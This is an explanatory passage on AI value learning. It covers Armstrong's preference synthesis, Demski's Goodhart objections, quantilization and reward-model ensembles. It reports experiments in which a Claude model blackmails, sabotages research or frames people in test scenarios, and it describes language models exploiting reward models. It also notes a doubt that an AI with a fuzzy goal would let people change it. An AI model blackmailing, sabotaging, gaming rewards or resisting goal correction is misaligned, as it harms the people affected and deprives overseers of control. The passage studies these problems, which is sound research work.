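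Armstrong returned to dogs and cats to explain why copying human judgements is not enough. He and his colleagues consistently misidentified one photo that apparently showed a cat, so a good classifier might have to overrule their label to capture what they mean by "dog". People might also deliberately mislabel a photo of a close friend holding a sign that says his captors will release him if they call the picture a dog. The classifier's boundary between dogs and cats also depends on the size of the network, the choice of training photos and the precautions against misleading images.

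Armstrong used these terms to reword the claim of the April essay. He had written there that the important thing was to model his uncertainty and overconfidence correctly. He now wrote that it was to "correctly model my fuzziness, and my extrapolation desiderata", along with any wishes about how to do the modelling and any mistakes he would want the AI to recognise. Modelling uncertainty had become only a means to this. He admitted that the standard was demanding. A system that met it would have had to recognise the problem of adversarial examples, such as a picture of a panda altered so that a network classifies it as a gibbon, before anyone had thought of them.

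The new wording also makes the grid world harder to generalise. The robot in that example has a correct figure to find. If people's verdicts depended on how the question was presented, as H's do, the robot would first need a rule for combining those verdicts.

One reader asked whether "moral uncertainty" could replace the new word. Another related it to fuzzy sets, in which an item can partly belong to a category, so an ambiguous photo might be 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Armstrong thought the ideas were related but was not sure they matched exactly.

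Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that fuzziness cannot also serve as a model of human behaviour. A weighted sum of utility functions can tell an AI what to do, but people often act in ways that don't maximise any utility function. If someone sometimes does what is best for total welfare and sometimes what is best for average welfare, should the AI conclude that the person has different utility functions at different times, and then blend them? Armstrong replied that he was not inferring values from behaviour, because that doesn't work. He had co-written a proof that an observer cannot work out someone's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational that person is. In 1919, for example, some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose. A spectator who assumed they wanted to win would have concluded only that they were playing badly.

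### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong's alternative, set out in Research Agenda v0.9 (June 2019), was to look for preferences in people's mental models. The agenda describes how to construct a synthesised utility, U_H, for one person at one time. Its basic unit is the partial preference, which compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it. To find preferences the person isn't currently thinking about, the AI asks brief hypothetical questions, because a long scenario could create a new preference.

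Machine learning would then group similar partial preferences and extend them to new situations. In a 2019 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said he was scaling each preference so that the best possible outcome scored 1 and the average outcome 0. The AI would multiply each scaled preference by its weight and add up the results. For preferences about what sort of person one is, which he considered more fragile, he suggested using a smooth minimum instead.

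The weights don't have to be exact. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that a powerful AI might create a very different future with a 45-55 mix of total and average utilitarianism than with a 50-50 mix. But people who say they are split between the two don't mean exactly 50-50, so if one mix avoids disaster, the other should too. He expected this to hold only once the synthesis included the rest of a person's preferences, because neither mix would be acceptable on its own.

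The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where concepts that usually go together no longer do. Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* uses the example of a race created to enjoy slavery. Freeing its members might do them no good, yet people could reasonably prefer that nobody create such a race. He proposed an automatic penalty for such situations, though other preferences could outweigh it. One commenter thought the penalty followed from maximisation, because an AI that greatly overrates one strange world will bring that world about, whereas an AI that underrates a good one only misses an opportunity.

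In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the agenda to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, count it as partly a red cube, or put it in an intermediate bin. Later, the robot faces a stream of objects unlike any it has seen, and it can press a button to stop them. If it ignores everything unfamiliar, it gains nothing by pressing. But if its categories have fuzzy boundaries, so that an object can partly belong to one, and it loses points for missing or misplacing an object, a cautious version may press the button to avoid losing points on objects it doesn't understand.

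Wei Dai doubted that machine learning could do the extending. People may value positive conscious experience, but nobody can say whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet do this. Another response, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, expressed sympathy with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of computing power have tended to outperform methods with human insight built in by hand. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that Sutton's examples, such as winning games, have a known measure of success, which value learning lacks. The same data can lead to many different utility functions, and he wanted the hand-built constraints to rule out the disastrous ones.

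The agenda aims to construct a utility function, whereas the 2019 design aims to limit the harm an AI can do while people's values remain unresolved. Armstrong wrote in the essay that the AI only needs to know that an uncertainty exists and estimate it well enough. But limiting harm also requires some of the agenda's results. As he pointed out in the interview, starting a nuclear war and switching on an orange light both have endless physical consequences, so a low-impact AI has to know something about human preferences to tell which one matters.

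The agenda was also more cautious about Goodhart than the essay was. Section 3.2 mentions arguments that maximising an approximation to U_H is safe if designers account properly for uncertainty and fuzziness, but adds that others dispute them.

### Patches that come with reasons

In section 3.3 of the agenda, Armstrong returned to patches and proposed "principled patching". People can estimate someone's values from what the person says, does, or would conclude after long reflection. These methods usually agree in everyday life, but each can fail, for example when people act irrationally or lie in court. Designers can add an exception for every failure they think of, but the remaining failures are likely to be ones they couldn't foresee.

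U_H provides a reason for each exception. A lie in court, for example, is an exception because the person's statement differs from their internal model. An AI that knows this can discount a dishonest answer in a job interview even if nobody has mentioned job interviews. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that it is much easier to generalise from an "error theory" than from a list of errors. This improves on his cleaning robot example, in which the robot had to guess what its patches had in common.

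Armstrong did not test this, but AI developers have since run comparable experiments on language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios that tempted Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training responses more often discussed the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap.

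A less similar dataset worked even better for its size. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself is never tempted. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material, Kutasov and colleagues reached the same rate of roughly 1% that had taken about 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

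This supports the idea that reasons help a model generalise from examples, but it doesn't test Armstrong's design, because nobody gave the model a utility function or an estimate of its designers' overconfidence. The experiment also compared demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning, which is not quite the same as comparing bare rules with explained ones, and the better responses may have differed in other ways too.

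Bare refusals can also generalise too widely. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal, only the reason for it, or both. Models given only the reason were less likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

Reasons don't always carry over, though. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action, including why they avoided the alternative, and another on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned one. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but neither did consistently better in more realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about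 Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two teams used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't show which of these made the difference.

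## Where value uncertainty fails: objections, replies and tests

Two months after Armstrong's essay, the alignment researcher Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted average of somewhat wrong proxies is itself a somewhat wrong proxy, and so, by Goodhart's law, unsafe to optimise hard. A Bayesian mixture may be closer to U, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to think it would fail less badly. He thought a mixture gives an AI only a weak reason to hedge, because the AI will still do something terrible according to one candidate if it is moderately better according to many others.

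### How the true utility gets outvoted

Suppose U is among the candidates with a weight of 0.4, and three wrong candidates have 0.2 each. If the same spending satisfies all three wrong candidates, a unit of budget spent on them adds 0.6 points of expected value, while a unit spent on U adds only 0.4. With linear returns, the AI spends nothing on U. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against the others, not its share of the resources, so Demski concluded that only a weight above one half guarantees U any consideration.

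Under square-root returns, by contrast, the share formula gives U 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31% of the budget, which produces 55% of U's maximum value. The split also depends on how much the rivals overlap. If each of the three needed separate spending, U would get the whole budget under linear returns and 57% of it under square-root returns.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if U is roughly linear in resources. If U drops steeply when some key value is lost, the AI must gain a lot elsewhere to justify the loss, so U's losses are likely to be limited. Demski agreed that the argument needed a further assumption but was reluctant to make one about resources. He suggested it might be better to assume that all the plausible candidates generalise from the same data about people, which makes it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. He admitted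 that this didn't seem quite strong enough either.

Suppose spending a unit of resources on familiar things adds one point under every candidate, while spending it on some exotic plan adds b points under only the wrong candidates, which have a total weight of 0.6. With linear returns, the AI sticks to the familiar things as long as 0.6b is less than 1, so U is safe until the AI finds a plan that scores at least 67% higher under the wrong candidates than anything familiar does. Demski expected a powerful search to find such plans. The candidates match in situations that people have given feedback on, but diverge in the far larger number of situations outside that range.

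One commenter thought the AI would ask people before trying anything that the candidate utility functions rated differently, because the answer would be so valuable. Demski replied that no AI would sacrifice an unlimited amount to get information. Once the AI can't find evidence to distinguish between the remaining candidates, it will optimise whatever mixture is left.

Demski also mentioned raising each candidate utility to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. This never sacrifices one candidate entirely, because the product is zero if any candidate scores zero. In the example above, U would get 40% of the budget even with linear returns, because maximising this product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of logarithms. Demski expected the proposal to have problems. One is that the product needs a meaningful zero point for every candidate, which ordinary utility functions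 don't have.

David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, agreed that uncertainty alone cannot fix the regressional and extremal kinds, but argued that it can help with the causal kind when no adversary is involved. If designers mistake endorphins for all of human happiness, an AI might fill the universe with drugged rats. If they instead split the weight equally between endorphins and a measure that requires real satisfaction, the AI has a reason to prefer satisfied people, who have endorphins too. Manheim conceded that this would not fix a bad enough mistake.

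Demski answered with an AI that is 50% sure it should make paperclips and 50% sure it should make staples. It has no particular reason to make some of each. It might design a hybrid that counts as both, but only if the hybrid takes less than twice the material of a plain paperclip or staple. At 90 to 10 odds, the limit falls to about 1.11 times the material. Manheim replied that causal mistakes are a special case, because acting on the true cause of what people want will tend to raise the other measures too, while the reverse is not true. Manheim suggested testing this on causal graphs but was unsure how.

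### Learning from hypotheses that are all wrong

Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least beats regressional Goodhart. The idea had been that an AI can discount high scores if it knows how noisy its proxy is. If U and the noise have equal variance, an option that scores 10 points above average is worth about 5. If the noise actually has four times the variance of U, the same option is worth only 2. An AI whose hypotheses all assume the smaller noise will keep expecting 5, however often such options turn out to be worth less, and will choose this option over one that is certainly worth 3.

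A calibrated learner would notice the pattern and correct it. If a learner is calibrated, things it gives a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this when its starting assumptions are wrong. Demski thought Armstrong's grid-world robot, which raises its estimate to one in three because people keep objecting, was doing something like calibration. But even a calibrated learner needs experience of its errors, and extremal Goodhart concerns plans unlike anything the AI has tried.

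The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Demski doubted that this holds for any real AI, because the AI is a small part of a world more complicated than any set of hypotheses it can represent. Without realizability, the AI's beliefs may never settle. For instance, suppose people approve of some action half the time, but the AI considers only the hypotheses that they approve one-third or two-thirds of the time. Each approval doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each disapproval halves them. After 100 verdicts, it is common to have ten more approvals than disapprovals, or the reverse, and either result makes the AI favor a false hypothesis by about a thousand to one. Later verdicts can make it just as confident in the other hypothesis.

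Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the correct utility must be among those the AI considers. He argued that his preference-synthesis agenda meets this requirement by defining the correct utility as whatever a specified procedure constructs from a person's preferences. That utility is then included by definition, as long as the AI considers enough possibilities. He added that nobody has to foresee every future problem if they can define something that will detect problems when they arise.

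Demski still expected an approach that doesn't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because humans don't exactly have a utility function. Armstrong's definition also moves much of the risk into the procedure. If the procedure's output misrepresents people's values, the AI can learn that output perfectly and still get those values wrong.

Charlie Steiner raised a related difficulty in a comment on Armstrong's essay. An AI that works out people's values from a single model of human behaviour may keep relying on that model in situations where the model fails. Considering more models doesn't solve this if the AI picks the one that predicts best, because the best predictor would be something like a microscopic simulation of a person, which predicts their actions without representing them as wanting anything. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem and suggested scoring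 models on other criteria as well as prediction, though nobody had yet defined those criteria.

An AI with poor hypotheses could still know that maximising its proxy would do harm. Armstrong explored this single fact in *All I know is Goodhart*. In the nail factory, the AI could then rule out the goal "twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails", which differs from the proxy by as much as the true goal does, but in the opposite direction. Armstrong noted that a more powerful AI can use this fact to exclude more candidate goals, because it can push its proxy higher.

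A commenter's example suggests that knowing its objective is incomplete would help an AI little in practice. People value x + 2y, but the AI maximises x alone, and x and y share a pool of 20. At first x is 2 and y is 10, for a total value of 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the pool and brings the total value to 30. Raising x further to 20 reduces y to zero, and the total value falls to 20. Even if the AI knew that it had missed one term and that some limit applied, it couldn't tell when to stop without knowing how much y matters and how much of the pool is unused.

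### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

Demski thought that adversarial Goodhart calls for randomisation, as when a driver must choose between two roads that may be mined. One such method is quantilization. The AI starts from a base distribution of fairly ordinary plans, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose a disastrous plan has a base probability of one in a million, but a flawed utility estimate ranks it first. A maximiser would always pick that plan, while a quantilizer would pick it at most once in 10,000 times.

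Demski liked that this ties the amount of optimisation to the AI's confidence. As the AI becomes more confident in U, it can safely choose from a smaller top fraction. Armstrong's mixture, by contrast, uses uncertainty to decide what to optimise but then optimises it without limit.

One commenter objected that the best 1% of all possible arrangements of Earth's atoms would still be mostly worthless. Demski replied that the base distribution covers actions or plans, such as random commands to a robot's motors, which are unlikely to rearrange a planet. The method's protection depends on the base distribution being safe, and perhaps on no other powerful AI changing the world in the meantime. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* draws on machine learning, treating extreme solutions as a kind of overfitting and proposing similar remedies.

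Manheim wondered how Armstrong's remedies could coexist, since one has the AI avoid ambiguous distant situations while another has it try to resolve the ambiguity.

### Values that nobody listed

None of these methods gives an AI information about a value that is missing from every candidate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the theorem behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The optimisation cannot converge while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, because the AI could still lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes.

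Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, since an omitted attribute may matter little or be unable to fall far. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which any omission leads to arbitrarily large losses, and diminishing returns help create these conditions. With logarithmic returns, for example, a tenfold rise in a listed value only makes up for a tenfold fall in an omitted one of equal importance. Limited resources cap the rise, but the loss grows without limit as the omitted value approaches zero. Diminishing returns therefore protect unlikely candidates included in a mixture but make it more dangerous to leave one out.

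Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. The first is for the AI to keep every unlisted attribute constant. Any gain on its proxy is then a real gain, but the AI has to protect things that nobody has named. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case, the AI could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so updating achieves nothing and people would do best to switch the AI off at once. If the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly, people can make steady progress by always listing the attributes they currently care about most. Combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state. All of this requires the AI to let people change its goal, but Wei Dai doubted that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal would allow that.

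In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong conceded that missing variables always leave a Goodhart problem. If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, for example, no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness. For this reason he turned to "model splintering", where the concepts in one model of the world break down in another. A network of detectors may measure carbon dioxide well until an AI tampers with them, after which low readings no longer mean clean air. Extending a concept correctly to the new situation is called "concept extrapolation". By the time of his 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on this at a company called Aligned AI.

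*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The researchers' algorithm compared unlabelled images from 50 test levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for each reading of the goal.

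| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy of always moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent maximising the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent told by a person which candidate was correct | 71.70% |

The third agent maximises a Bayesian mixture with equal weights. It had no new information about the reward, yet its improvement over the standard agent was half that of the agent given a person's answer. The test used 50,000 levels, so chance differences between levels can't explain the gap. But the game suited the method, since an agent can often collect the coin and still go right, and the correct reward was one of only two candidates. Finding that candidate was the harder part, and the algorithm that found it is proprietary.

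### Combining learned rewards

Language models offer a broader test. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then optimise a language model to score well on it. The language model often learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers can treat several reward models as candidate utility functions and combine their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

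In early experiments, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a "gold" reward model to stand in for U. Almost every way of combining reward models beat using just one. When the system picked the best of many answers and 25% of the preference labels were noisy, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but optimising its minimum reward or penalising disagreement between the models did not. When the language model was instead trained against the rewards, even these two methods needed a small additional penalty for drifting from the original model to eliminate over-optimisation.

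*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still succeeded because every member made the same mistake, which is a limit to all such methods. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved how quickly averaging reward models helps when they come from, for example, different training runs.

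Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three methods are closely related. They derived the formula

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

where β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If eight judges score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the mean is 0.8. The formula gives 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1. The disagreement penalty approximates it well at β = 1 but gives −0.09 at β = 0.1, which is lower than any judge's score.

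When an AI must pick one answer, ranking answers by this formula is the same as averaging −e^(−score/β) across the judges. That expression has diminishing returns, so giving each candidate diminishing returns before averaging produces a kind of smooth minimum. Unlike a strict minimum, it accounts for probability, so a candidate with a probability of 10^−24 has almost no influence unless the loss it predicts exceeds about 55β. Hahami and colleagues did not test the formula on a language model, and noted that it helps only if the reward model's uncertainty is well calibrated.

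In a recent comparison, the choice of method made little difference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems and used five judges to select one. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. These differences are within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every method selected a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available.

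Shared errors help explain why adding judges has limited value. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

variance of one judge × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance only to 60% of one judge's, and no number of judges brings it below 50%. Selecting the highest-scoring answer then favours answers that the remaining error overrates. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the upper limit on how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its true quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of answers searched. Searching a million answers instead of 32 roughly doubles that limit.

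Afrin and Shihab also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as if long answers were better. An AI that estimates Δ from disagreement among its candidates would also miss an error they all share, so it needs outside evidence, such as the complaints Armstrong's robot learns from. For maths problems, an answer key can provide that evidence. But on open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of −0.21 between the scores of two outside judges from different model families.
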